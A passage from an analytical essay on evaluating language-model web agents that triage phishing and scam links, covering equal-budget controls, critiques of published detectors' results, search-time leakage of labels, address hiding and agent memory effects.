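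The evaluator should therefore remove the collector's thoughts, notes and provisional verdicts before the replay, and keep the actions, pages, screenshots and network traffic. Some hints will remain. For example, the action log will show if the collector left a site early without filling in the form, which may mean it had decided the site was harmless. To measure the effect of the written reasoning, the evaluator can replay a sample of traces with and without it. If the adjudicator repeats more of the collector's mistakes when it can read the reasoning, its verdicts are not independent of the collector's.

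The effects of model and collection are also harder to separate when one model both gathers and judges the evidence. Upgrading that model changes how the agent does both (GPT-5, for example, ran extra searches), so part of the gain attributed to the model comes through interaction.

A crossed test can separate the two parts if it includes agents driven by different models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new adjudicator reaches a recall of 0.78 on traces collected by an agent with the new model, as before, but 0.70 on traces collected by the same agent with the old model. Better collection by the new model then raises that adjudicator's recall by 8 points. A team choosing between two models for a complete agent can ignore the distinction, because it gets both benefits. To decide whether to let its current model browse, however, a team needs to compare that model's results on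 a snapshot with its results on traces it collected itself.

### The same budget without the clicks

An agent uses much more computation on each link than a model that reads one snapshot. More computation can improve a verdict without any clicking, because the model can reason for longer or answer several times and take a majority vote. The fifth system might beat the second only because it used more computation. To rule this out, an equal-budget control gives the static model as much computation as the agent.

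This control has overturned many claims about teams of language models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies that compared such teams with single models. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a model that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. In one set of results, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the five agents' answers before any debate 74.7%.

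The static model's extra budget can take several forms:

- Tokens, the units in which models read and write text. The static model may use as many as the agent did, for example by reasoning longer about the snapshot.
- Time. The static system has as many seconds as the agent, including the wait for the page to load.
- Repeated votes. The static model gives as many separate verdicts as the agent's budget would buy.

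If an agent uses 60,000 tokens on a link and one snapshot verdict uses 5,000, the budget buys 12 verdicts. Thirteen would be a better choice, because an odd number avoids ties and a slightly larger budget favours the static model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains why the direction matters, and his rule carries over to triage:

| Static model's budget | Static model does as well or better | Static model does worse |
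|---|---|---|
| No larger than the agent's | Interaction brought no gain in this test | Undecided, because the agent's larger budget may explain its lead |
| At least as large as the agent's | Undecided if larger, because the extra budget may explain the result | The agent's lead doesn't come from a larger budget |

When the budgets are exactly equal, either outcome settles the comparison. However, an agent that beats one static model might still lose to another use of the same budget.

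Voting makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If a model flags the voicemail snapshot 30% of the time, a majority of 13 independent votes will flag it only about 6% of the time. If the model flags a page 70% of the time, the majority will flag it about 94% of the time. Voting therefore tends to help on easier malicious sites and hurt on harder ones. The evaluator could require fewer votes to flag a site, which would catch more malicious sites but also raise more false alarms. The evaluator should choose this threshold using a separate set of sites, so that the static model gets a fair chance without being tuned on the test sites.

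In theory, clicking can provide information that repeated votes can't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when several agents have the same evidence, messages between them add no information about the right answer. The same reasoning applies to repeated verdicts on one snapshot. They can help a model notice the generic wording of the voicemail notice, but they can't reveal a login form that the snapshot doesn't contain. The proof doesn't establish which approach will score higher, since a model may be missing clues that are already in the snapshot.

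*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) tested this trade-off on web agents. An agent based on the small open model Gemma 3 12B attempted 62 tasks on rebuilt websites from the WebArena benchmark. When the agent said it had finished, the researchers asked it to check again, which often led it to take more actions. These checks raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens for longer reasoning before each action, or for votes between possible actions, added less than 3 percentage points.

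The result modestly supports the idea that new evidence can help an agent more than further thought. A five-point difference on 62 tasks is only about three tasks, and asking the agent to check again too many times made it worse. The tasks also required actions, such as changing an address, so an agent that stopped too early was bound to fail, whereas in triage a model can sometimes reach the right verdict without acting.

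The choice of budget can affect the result, so it helps to report results under more than one. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent, first at an equal number of model calls and then at an equal number of attempts, which allowed the team two to three times as much computation. The team did not beat the single agent under either rule, which makes the conclusion more convincing than one comparison would.

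Token budgets are also hard to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a model provider's token counts were unreliable, so it matched requested budgets instead. But a model may not use its full budget. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 55.1% of questions correctly with a requested budget of 1,000 tokens and 54.7% with 10,000, and by one count it used fewer than 1,300 tokens even with the larger budget.

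A triage evaluator can test the static model at several budgets, up to and beyond the agent's, and record the tokens, seconds and money that each run actually used. If the static model's recall levels off far below the agent's while benign recall stays similar, a larger budget for the same snapshot is unlikely to close the gap.

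## What the published comparisons show

Four published studies each contain part of the five-system comparison. They differ most in whether the researchers also gave the agent's own model a snapshot to judge. Without that test, it is impossible to tell whether an agent does better because its model is better or because it has better evidence.

| System | Models tested | Same model on a snapshot? | What else changed with the agent |
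|---|---|---|---|
| TraceScope | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast | No | The model, the browser and the definition of phishing |
| ScamFerret | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | The prompt, the number of steps, and access to search and registration records |
| MemoPhishAgent | Not named | Apparently | Search, memory and probably the mix of test sites |
| FraudSMSWalker | Qwen3.6-Plus | Yes | Nothing, but the browser had nothing new to find |

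Stronger models have appeared since all four tests were run. ScamFerret's April 2024 scores are outdated, but it is the only one of the four studies that tested several models both with and without the agent.

### Where TraceScope's extra finds lie

In its main test, TraceScope had a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for PhishVLM, the best of the three older detectors. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gap as confirming that interacting with a site exposes phishing that snapshots miss, but their breakdown by site type provides little direct support for that interpretation.

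After the test, an analyst sorted 118 of the phishing sites into five types. The paper reports recall for each type as a percentage, and the percentages convert to these counts:

| Type of phishing site | Sites | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishVLM | TraceScope | TraceScope's lead over PhishVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a brand | 76 | 4 | 23 | 24 | 56 | 32 |
| Weak or missing branding | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
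| Seeks a crypto wallet or personal data instead of a login | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Behind a gate, such as a CAPTCHA | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reveals its purpose after a chat or several clicks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 118 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 80 | 52 |

TraceScope's lead of 52 sites over PhishVLM is a net figure, since PhishVLM may have caught some sites that TraceScope missed. Only 2 of those 52 come from the two types of site that the analyst defined by a gate or a hidden step. On the gated sites, TraceScope did no better than Phishpedia, which can't click.

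The number is small partly because the sample had only 14 such sites and partly because TraceScope failed at most of the gates it met. In one arithmetic puzzle, the collector read a minus sign as a plus and answered 6 instead of 4. In another, given "7 + 7", it typed "77". Some sites kept serving new challenges even after it had solved one correctly. Even if TraceScope had caught all 14 sites, its lead would have grown only from 52 to 63, so these two types could not have explained most of the gap.

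Some of the other 50 finds may still have come from interacting with the page. The login form on a page that imitates a brand can be one click away, as it was for 11% of pages in the 2022 study behind PhishIntention. Entering a made-up password can also provide evidence on any page with a form.

However, several of the paper's examples needed no click to look suspicious:

- A page aimed at Korean speakers had no logo, but its landing page showed email and password fields and a warning that the account might be restricted.
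- The Google Forms page asked for a Social Security number in plain view.
- A page imitating Orange, the French telecoms company, sat on a free GoDaddy subdomain, so its address already conflicted with its branding.

A recent language model might well have flagged all three from a snapshot. A logo matcher would struggle with the first two, and *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* lists the same weakness among the limitations of another screenshot classifier. That weakness probably explains much of TraceScope's 18-site lead in the second and third rows of the table.

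The 32 extra finds on brand-imitating pages are harder to explain, because the older detectors were built to catch such pages. PhishIntention found 4 of 76. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small disguises and modern page styling defeated its strict matching of text and layout. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, PhishIntention had a recall of 46% on SocPhish and 37% on DynaPD, a set of phishing sites that researchers built to mimic real attacks. Its recall on TR-OP was 71% in one table and 63% in another. PhishLLM, the system behind the PhishVLM baseline, had a recall of 72% to 77% on the three datasets.

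The sites differ, so these figures don't prove that anything went wrong in the TraceScope test, but they are a reason to check how the baselines were run there. Outdated brand lists, a faulty installation or snapshots of cloaked pages served to a recognisable browser could each have lowered the baselines' scores. Any of these would have widened TraceScope's lead even if its clicks contributed nothing.

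The breakdown also omits more than half of the phishing sites. The paper gives the total as 241, but the published recalls match, to four decimal places, 188 sites found by TraceScope and 61 by PhishVLM out of 242. The breakdown sorts 118 sites, which leaves about 124 unsorted. TraceScope found 108 of those and PhishVLM found 33, so the unsorted sites account for 75 of the 127 more sites that TraceScope found overall.

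TraceScope's recall was 87% on the 124 unsorted sites and 68% on the 118 sorted ones. Random selection would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times, so the sorted sites are probably not representative. The paper doesn't explain how the analyst chose them. Many of the unsorted sites may have required a click, or almost none may have, so the share of 2 in 52 can't be extended to them.

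Testing the same models on the snapshot alone would settle much of this. The paper's appendices contain prompts, a sample incident report, pictures of failed challenges and a projection of scores at other prevalences, but no run in which Claude or Grok judged only the snapshot. Zhang and colleagues leave "broader ablations", meaning tests that remove one part of the system at a time, to ongoing work, though they could run this one on the traces they already hold. The published result shows that the whole system found about three times as many phishing sites as the best baseline, but not how much each part contributed.

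### One prompt against an agent in ScamFerret

Nakano and colleagues tested the same models with a single prompt and as agents. In the single-prompt condition, the model received the address, the content of the top page and a list of features common in scams, then answered once. In the agent condition, it could use ScamFerret's tools before answering. The main comparison used 1,600 English-language sites, half of them scams, divided equally among online shopping, technical support, cryptocurrency and investment.

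| Accuracy | One prompt | Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.833 | 0.972 | 0.139 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.781 | 0.887 | 0.106 |

The total gain from GPT-3.5 with one prompt to GPT-4 as an agent is 0.169. The agent contributes 0.137 of this, averaged over the two models, and the model contributes 0.032, averaged over the two setups. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was nearly the same with one prompt (0.030) as with the agent (0.034), so the interaction between model and agent is only 0.004. If the starting model is Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the total gain is 0.19, of which the agent contributes about 0.12 and the model about 0.07.

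By this measure, using an agent mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 as an agent beat GPT-4 with one prompt by more than ten percentage points. With GPT-4, using an agent raised recall from 0.790 to 0.964 and benign recall from 0.875 to 0.980, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more sites.

The relative gains from the agent and the stronger model were different on shopping sites in English, German and Japanese. On these sites, the agent added 0.102 for GPT-4 but only 0.056 for GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 0.019 with a single prompt and 0.065 with the agent. GPT-4 made better use of the tools on these sites, so a single figure for the agent's effect would be misleading even within this study.

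A comparison with older software makes the agent's gain look smaller. Nakano and colleagues retrained two classifiers for fraudulent shops, Beyond Phish and Scamdog Millionaire, on 1,600 other English sites. On the 400 English shopping sites in the test, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.873 |
| Beyond Phish | 0.883 |
| Scamdog Millionaire | 0.915 |
| GPT-3.5 agent | 0.923 |
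| GPT-4 agent | 0.993 |

Both older classifiers beat GPT-4 given a single prompt. The GPT-3.5 agent beat Scamdog Millionaire by three sites out of 400. The GPT-4 agent led single-prompt GPT-4 by 12 points but the best static system by 8, so an evaluator who tests only one static baseline may choose a weak one and overstate the agent's advantage.

The cause of the agent effect is also unclear. Besides reading further pages, the agent could look up outside information, and its ten actions allowed far more computation than a single answer. Its prompt required it to alternate written reasoning with actions, whereas the single prompt was brief and asked for a verdict and a reason. The agent didn't work through forms or gates, so the test provides little evidence about collection that requires those interactions.

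In their explanations, GPT-4 cited user reviews for 64% of sites and GPT-3.5 for only 2%. GPT-3.5 mostly opened pages and read their text, yet on the four English scam types it gained almost as much from the agent as GPT-4 did. Reviews therefore can't explain much of GPT-3.5's gain. The gain might come from reading further pages or from domain information, which GPT-3.5 cited in 40% of its explanations. It might also come from the change of prompt, and a study without browsing suggests that this effect could be large.

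*PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 500 phishing pages and 500 legitimate ones from a public collection of saved pages. It compared a direct question, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and a debate. In the debate, four copies of the model examined different aspects of the page, a fifth checked whether they agreed, and a sixth gave the verdict.

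| GPT-4o mini on saved pages | Recall | Benign recall | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.974 | 0.366 | 0.670 | 4.7 s |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.934 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 10.5 s |
| Debate | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 37.5 s |

Changing the prompt raised accuracy by 24 points, more than any of ScamFerret's gains from an agent. The direct question was an unusually poor starting point, because it led the model to flag 317 of the 500 legitimate pages. ScamFerret's single prompt worked much better, which left less room for improvement. Still, an effect of this size is a strong reason to give the static model the agent's instructions too.

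The debate's further gain of three points is less certain. With the step-by-step prompt, the model answered "uncertain" on 50 pages, and Li and colleagues counted all 50 as errors. If it had been forced to choose and got half of them right, its accuracy would have been 0.932, almost the same as the debate's. The debate also took more than three times as long and used the page's HTML, which the direct question left out.

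### The mix of sites behind MemoPhishAgent's scores

The closest thing to the full five-system comparison is a set of tests by Chen and colleagues, which compared MemoPhishAgent with three reduced versions. The first was a single prompt containing the page's text and a screenshot. The second was a workflow that used the agent's five tools in a fixed order and stopped early if it had enough evidence. The third was an agent that chose its tools freely but had no memory of earlier cases.

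| Version | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.711 | 0.970 | 0.847 |
| Fixed workflow | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.635 |
| Agent without memory | 0.637 | 0.916 | 0.801 |
| Full agent | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.966 |

The full agent has much higher accuracy, but accuracy depends on the share of malicious sites in the test set, and these four figures don't appear to come from test sets with the same share. Readers can check this because recall, precision and accuracy together determine that share.

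Write A for accuracy, R for recall, P for precision and π for prevalence. The system misses a share π(1 − R) of all sites. It correctly flags a share πR. Since a fraction P of its alarms are correct, it raises πR/P alarms in total, and πR(1/P − 1) of them are false. Misses and false alarms make up all the errors, so

1 − A = π[(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)],

and therefore

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)].

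For the single prompt, this gives 0.1527 / (0.2889 + 0.0222) = 0.49. Once the prevalence is known, benign recall follows as well, because it is one minus the false alarms divided by the harmless sites:

benign recall = 1 − πR(1/P − 1) / (1 − π).

| Version | Implied prevalence | Implied benign recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Fixed workflow | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Agent without memory | 0.47 | 0.95 |
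| Full agent | 0.22 | 0.98 |

On TR-OP, where exactly half of the links are phishing, the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 0.50 for all four systems in the paper's full table of results. On SocPhish, where 516 of 2,765 links are phishing, it should return 0.19. The full agent's results give a value close to that, and a second set of its results in the appendix gives 0.20. But the figures for five versions of the agent that each lack one tool imply a prevalence between 0.50 and 0.56, well above 0.19.

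Most likely, Chen and colleagues ran the full agent on all of SocPhish and the reduced versions on a roughly balanced selection from it, although they don't mention such a selection in the main text or the appendix. A reporting error is also possible, since the full agent's published F1 is 0.903 but its published precision and recall give 0.920. This discrepancy doesn't remove the problem, because if the F1 is right and the precision is wrong, the implied prevalence is still only about 0.18.

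The difference in mix exaggerates the agent's lead in accuracy. At SocPhish's true prevalence, the single prompt's accuracy would be about

0.187 × 0.711 + 0.813 × 0.979 = 0.93,

instead of the published 0.85. The full agent's lead would then shrink from 12 percentage points to about 4.

Recall and benign recall don't depend on prevalence, so they allow a fairer comparison, provided that the selected links were typical of the whole dataset. The full agent's recall for phishing links was 20 percentage points higher than the single prompt's, and both cleared the same share of harmless links.

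But in this test, the gain seems to depend on the agent's memory of its verdicts about similar pages. Without that memory, the agent found fewer phishing links and cleared slightly fewer harmless ones than a model prompted once with the page's text and a screenshot, even though the agent could still read the page, inspect images, follow links and search the web in any order.

The fixed workflow found more phishing links than the single prompt but wrongly flagged about half of the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to fixed steps that raise an alarm on weak evidence. More evidence can apparently make a verdict worse if the system treats every oddity as a warning.

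One of the single-tool tests bears more directly on interaction. It removed Extract Targets, which picks out links and redirects for the agent to investigate next. Recall barely changed, from 0.914 for the full agent to 0.910 without the tool, but implied benign recall fell from 0.98 to 0.57. If the two groups of links are comparable, following links mainly helped the agent clear harmless pages and did little to uncover phishing. This is surprising because researchers tend to describe interaction as a way to reveal hidden attacks, and a study reporting only recall would have missed it. The result needs confirmation on a single set of links.

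The SocPhish figures for PhishIntention, an older detector, imply a prevalence of 0.50. The single prompt's figures imply a similar prevalence, so the two may have been tested on the same selection.

| On SocPhish | Recall | Implied benign recall |
|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Single prompt | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Full agent | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Replacing PhishIntention with a single prompt to a language model raised recall by 25 points, out of the 45-point gap between PhishIntention and the full agent. TraceScope compares only the equivalents of PhishIntention and the full agent, without the single-prompt step in between. The SocPhish figures are a reason to expect that the model alone would close a good part of TraceScope's gap, though the proportions may differ.

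On the two public datasets, MemoPhishAgent had higher recall but wrongly flagged more harmless sites. On DynaPD, it found 94% of the phishing sites, compared with PhishLLM's 77%, but cleared only 72% of the harmless ones (its benign recall), compared with 94%. PhishLLM was more accurate overall, at 0.858 against 0.828. On TR-OP, the agent's recall was 27 points higher and its benign recall about 7 points lower. Chen and colleagues say that they prioritise recall because an outside service checks the agent's alarms. This is sensible for their deployment, though some of the gain on these datasets may come from flagging sites more readily.

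### Browsing with nothing left to find

FraudSMSWalker's two-by-two test avoids most of these problems. Zhou and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, on the same 699 cases in all four conditions. They varied only whether the model opened a simplified local copy of the page in a browser or received its contents as text, and whether it could see the address.

| Condition | Fraud recall | Benign recall | Accuracy | Correct cases |
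|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, address hidden | 29.8% | 83.1% | 57.8% | 404 |
| Text, address hidden | 35.8% | 76.6% | 57.2% | 400 |
| Browser, address visible | 75.9% | 26.2% | 49.8% | 348 |
| Text, address visible | 47.0% | 56.9% | 52.2% | 365 |

With addresses hidden, the browsing model got four more of the 699 cases right than the text model did. It cleared 24 more harmless cases but caught 20 fewer frauds, so the two models disagreed on at least 44 verdicts. Chance could easily produce a split of 24 to 20.

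When addresses were visible, the browsing model was slightly less accurate overall than the text model. It caught 96 more frauds but wrongly flagged 113 more harmless cases. Its accuracy was below the 52.5% that always answering "benign" would give.

Showing the address lowered accuracy by 8 points with the browser and 5 with text, even though addresses are real evidence that analysts rely on. It also raised the share of cases flagged, from 23% to 75% with the browser and from 29% to 45% with text. From the traces, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the browsing model often treated unofficial domains and numeric addresses as signs of fraud, which produced many false alarms. That would explain why showing the address led to more alarms, but not why the increase was so much larger with the browser. A browsing model may see the address repeatedly as it works and give it more weight each time,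 but the published results can't confirm this.

Zhou and colleagues infer that browser interaction adds little to the accuracy of verdicts once addresses are hidden. But the buttons on the local pages led to nothing, so the test supports this conclusion only for pages where interaction can't reveal anything more.

The test is still useful as a control for the extra steps and computation that browsing involves, which made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy on these pages. A companion test could use sites with working pages behind their buttons, such as the resettable sites in RiskChainBench. The text model would receive only the landing page and the browsing model could go further, so any additional gain would come mainly from what it found beyond the landing page.

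## Answers the agent can look up

An agent that can search the web may reach the right verdict without exploring the suspicious site, for example by finding the fake voicemail page's domain on a public list of phishing sites.

Such lookups are useful, but they add little for a team that already checks every link against threat feeds, as the phishing workflow in *LEGION* does. That team needs the agent for links nobody has reported yet.

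| Source of the answer | How it gives the verdict away | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Scam lists and phishing feeds | An entry names the site | Block the lists and their copies |
| Review sites and forums | Victims complain, or customers praise a real shop | Turn search off, or use unreported sites |
| Registration and reputation records | The domain is days old, or a blocklist includes it | Withhold the records, or match sites on age |
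| The model's training data | The model recognises the address | Ask for a verdict with no tools and no page |
| The agent's memory | Earlier verdicts on similar pages decide the new one | Reset or freeze the memory |

### Reasons in ScamFerret's explanations

Nakano and colleagues counted the kinds of evidence that ScamFerret cited in its explanations for 2,400 sites, half of them scams. One explanation could cite several kinds. With GPT-4, the most common were:

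| Evidence cited | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Domain information | 77.8% |
| User reviews | 64.3% |
| Unusual prices or offers | 46.0% |
| Psychological pressure | 33.2% |
| Certificate information | 32.1% |
| Contact details | 25.9% |

The top two come largely from outside the site, but the figures are keyword counts. The researchers read 120 explanations of correct verdicts, drew up 47 keywords, and searched all the explanations for them. Any explanation containing "domain" counted as citing domain information, and any containing "report" or "negative" counted as citing user reviews. An explanation saying that the agent had found no reviews would also count. The reasons cited in an explanation also don't show what decided the verdict.

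The agent could probably have looked up the label in many cases. The researchers took the scam sites from seven public sources, including scam directories and warning lists, which they consulted in the first week of April 2024, and ran the experiments that same month. GPT-4 often searched for a site's domain name followed by "review", and one of the sources, ScamGuard, keeps its listings in a "reviews" section. The legitimate sites came from Curlie, a human-edited web directory, and Trustpilot, a review platform, so every site taken from Trustpilot already had a page of customer reviews. Nakano and colleagues describe no step that blocked these sources, and they don't report how often the agent retrieved them.

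The labels may also depend on the same search results, because three security engineers checked each site using search engines as well as the page itself. If the engineers and the agent both believed a mistaken complaint, the agent's wrong verdict would count as correct.

GPT-3.5's results showed that reviews can't explain all of ScamFerret's success. Lookups also caused errors. Some legitimate sites had bad reviews, which contributed to false alarms. In a few of the missed scams, GPT-4 found no reviews and took this as a sign that the site was legitimate. A newly opened scam site has no reviews either, so an agent that reasons this way may do worse on new sites than its published score.

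MemoPhishAgent's results give a more direct estimate of how much search helps. When Chen and colleagues removed its search tool, recall fell from 0.91 to 0.76, and the published figures imply that benign recall fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Removing the tool that picks out links to follow barely changed recall, so in this test search apparently helped find phishing more than following links did. Chen and colleagues also seem to have tested both reduced versions on similar mixes of links, which makes the gap between them more trustworthy.

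The search tool might have found the official website of an imitated brand, which is ordinary investigation. It might also have found a report naming the suspicious link, which is close to finding the label. Chen and colleagues don't distinguish between these cases. Some of the abuse reports used to create the SocPhish labels may have been public.

### Test answers on the open web

Researchers have measured this problem more carefully in agents that answer exam questions. They call it search-time contamination, meaning that an agent finds the test's answers while searching.

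In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on three public benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. Two of the agents were at least ten percentage points more accurate on those questions than on the rest. Because those questions might have been easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only about half a point, because so few questions were involved.

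This estimate is probably low, since Han and colleagues counted only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined what the agents read on any website, using six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak, and each has an equivalent in triage:

| Leak in a medical test | Equivalent in triage |
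|---|---|
| A search result whose address points to the benchmark or a likely host of it | A search result from a scam list |
| The question's text or source, without the answer | A description of the campaign that doesn't name this site |
| The question with its answer | An entry that names this site as a scam |

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer online for 24% of the 2,089 questions tested. The share of its provisional answers that were correct rose from 19% just before it found an answer to 79% just after, though this somewhat overstates the effect because the researchers counted "no answer yet" as wrong. Search results from benchmark-related web addresses didn't help by themselves. On another benchmark, MedQA, the agent was right on 88% of the questions where such a result appeared and 93% of the others. A triage evaluator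 should therefore check whether the pages an agent read contained the label, since a visit to a scam list is weak evidence that the agent saw it.

Finding the answer also doesn't always change the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, because the model could already answer nearly all of them. Measuring how many verdicts lookups changed requires a comparison with search turned off, since the number of leaks only shows how many they might have changed.

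An agent restricted to reputable sources can still find the answers if the test came from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the same 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles. Similarly, an agent limited to trusted security feeds will find many of the labels if the malicious sites came from one of them, such as PhishTank.

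### Lookups on, off and blocked

The most informative control varies browsing and lookups separately. These recalls are invented:

| | Lookups off | Lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Interactive browsing | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Browsing adds 0.16 without lookups and 0.08 with them, because lookups also catch some of the sites that browsing exposes. A team that already checks every link against good feeds should expect a gain closer to 0.08. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would give 0.28. ScamFerret makes this kind of comparison between a single prompt and the full agent.

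To turn lookups off, the evaluator has to confine the browser to the suspicious site and the pages it leads to, because an agent with an unrestricted browser can open a search engine even without a search tool. When lookups are allowed, an agent may still not make any. Wu and colleagues let two of ScamWorld's agents, based on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash, open a search engine and several services for checking websites, but neither did so in 100 episodes. These agents were running errands and had no instruction to investigate. In contrast, ScamFerret's prompt described its lookup tools, and GPT-4 retrieved the registration record for 99.5% of sites. Results with lookups on should therefore include the number of lookups the agent made.

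A less drastic control leaves search on and blocks the sources of the labels. The agent can still do legitimate research, such as finding an imitated brand's real address, but blocking every source is hard. Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded copies of restricted benchmarks, sometimes after removing the marker text meant to identify them. Scam lists have copies too, so after each run the evaluator can search everything the agent retrieved for the site's domain and read the matches.

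Blocking sources can also lower an agent's score by more than the loss of the answers would explain. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, six models without tools answered an average of 26% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6% when they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed every supporting document. The useless results apparently led the models away from answers they could give without searching. If a triage agent's recall drops when the evaluator blocks scam lists, this effect may account for some of the drop. A third run without search helps show how much.

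Another option is to limit search to material older than the test case, but ordinary date filters let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, limiting Google results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

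Some pages had changed since their original date, and some old articles had a sidebar with new headlines. Other pages had the wrong date. A few revealed the answer by leaving something out, such as a timeline of conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war. The leaks made a model look much better at forecasting. The Brier score measures forecasting error, and always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

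Domain records have the same weakness because a lookup returns the current record. If the registrar has suspended a phishing domain since the visit, the record may show the suspension. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, dated copies of the web. For triage, the evaluator could save the search results and registration record when a link first arrives, then give every system those copies.

Sites that nobody has reported avoid most of these problems. LiveBrowseComp similarly uses 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days and exclude widely reported events. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2%, compared with up to 44.5% on the older BrowseComp. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets.

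A triage evaluator could take links from employees' reports on the day they arrive, confirm that the main feeds and a web search return nothing about them, and run the agent immediately. People who have examined the sites themselves would have to supply the labels later. If the agent does much worse on these sites than on listed ones when it has lookups, but equally well on both when it doesn't, the lookups probably account for the difference.

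### Hiding the address

Even without tools, a model may recognise an address from its training data. This probably helps more with harmless sites than with malicious ones, because popular domains appear all over the web and most phishing domains disappear within days. An evaluator can test this by giving the model only the address and asking for a verdict. A high score could also come from clues in the address itself, such as a misspelled brand, so the evaluator should compare scores on addresses from before and after the model's training.

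Hiding a site's address prevents the agent from recognizing it and makes the site much harder to look up. Zhou and colleagues withheld addresses, domains, redirects and reputation data in FraudSMSWalker's main test. The same information can leak through a support email address, the page's text or a form's destination, so the evaluator has to remove it there too.

A mismatched domain is real evidence, and hiding the domain removes it. A perfect copy of PayPal's login page may differ from the original only in its address, and without the address even an expert can't tell them apart. In FraudSMSWalker's audit of 140 cases, people judged that 96% still had enough other evidence, but Zhou and colleagues designed the benchmark with this problem in mind.

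In ScamWorld, hiding the address lowered the share of scams that agents identified by only about 4 percentage points when Wu and colleagues asked them directly (across 1,082 matched pairs of runs), and by 2 points during errands. Only 3.2% of the agents' warnings cited the address alone. But every ScamWorld site displays a warning sign before the harmful step, so the agents nearly always had other evidence. Hiding the address could reduce detection much more on ordinary phishing pages. Even in ScamWorld, the odds that an agent was deceived were about 2.4 times as high on sites with a plausible domain of their own, though this association doesn't prove that the domain was the cause.

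Replacing the address is sometimes better than hiding it. The evaluator can give a fake parcel page a new, unused domain with the same features, such as a courier's name followed by extra words. The domain still doesn't match the courier's real one, but a search for it finds nothing. The difference between the agent's results with the original and substitute addresses measures the effect of recognizing the address or looking it up. The difference between its results with the substitute and with no visible address measures the value of the address as evidence. This method also works for a little-known legitimate shop if the evaluator changes the shop's name throughout. It fails for PayPal's genuine login page, as do RiskChainBench's random addresses.

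### Verdicts carried over in memory

An agent with a memory can look up its own earlier answers. MemoPhishAgent can decide a new case by a vote of stored verdicts, so its gain from memory depends partly on which links it saw earlier. Chen and colleagues don't report the order of the links or test a different order.

Suppose that a campaign has ten copies of one site. The agent investigates the first three separately, with a 60% chance of flagging each, and decides the other seven by a vote of those three verdicts. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

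3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

Average recall is (3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.648) / 10 = 0.63, almost the same as without memory. But in any single run, the last seven verdicts are all right or all wrong, so recall on the campaign is either at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. If some copies are easier to recognise than others, the order in which the agent sees them determines which verdicts the rest inherit.

Three ways of running the test control for this:

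- Empty the memory before every site. The score then reflects the investigation alone.
- Fill the memory with earlier links, then freeze it. Every test site gets the same help, and the order no longer matters.
- Let the memory grow, with links in the order they arrived. This is closest to deployment. A random order would let the agent judge a link from January using verdicts from May, so the evaluator should shuffle only links from the same day and repeat the run several times.

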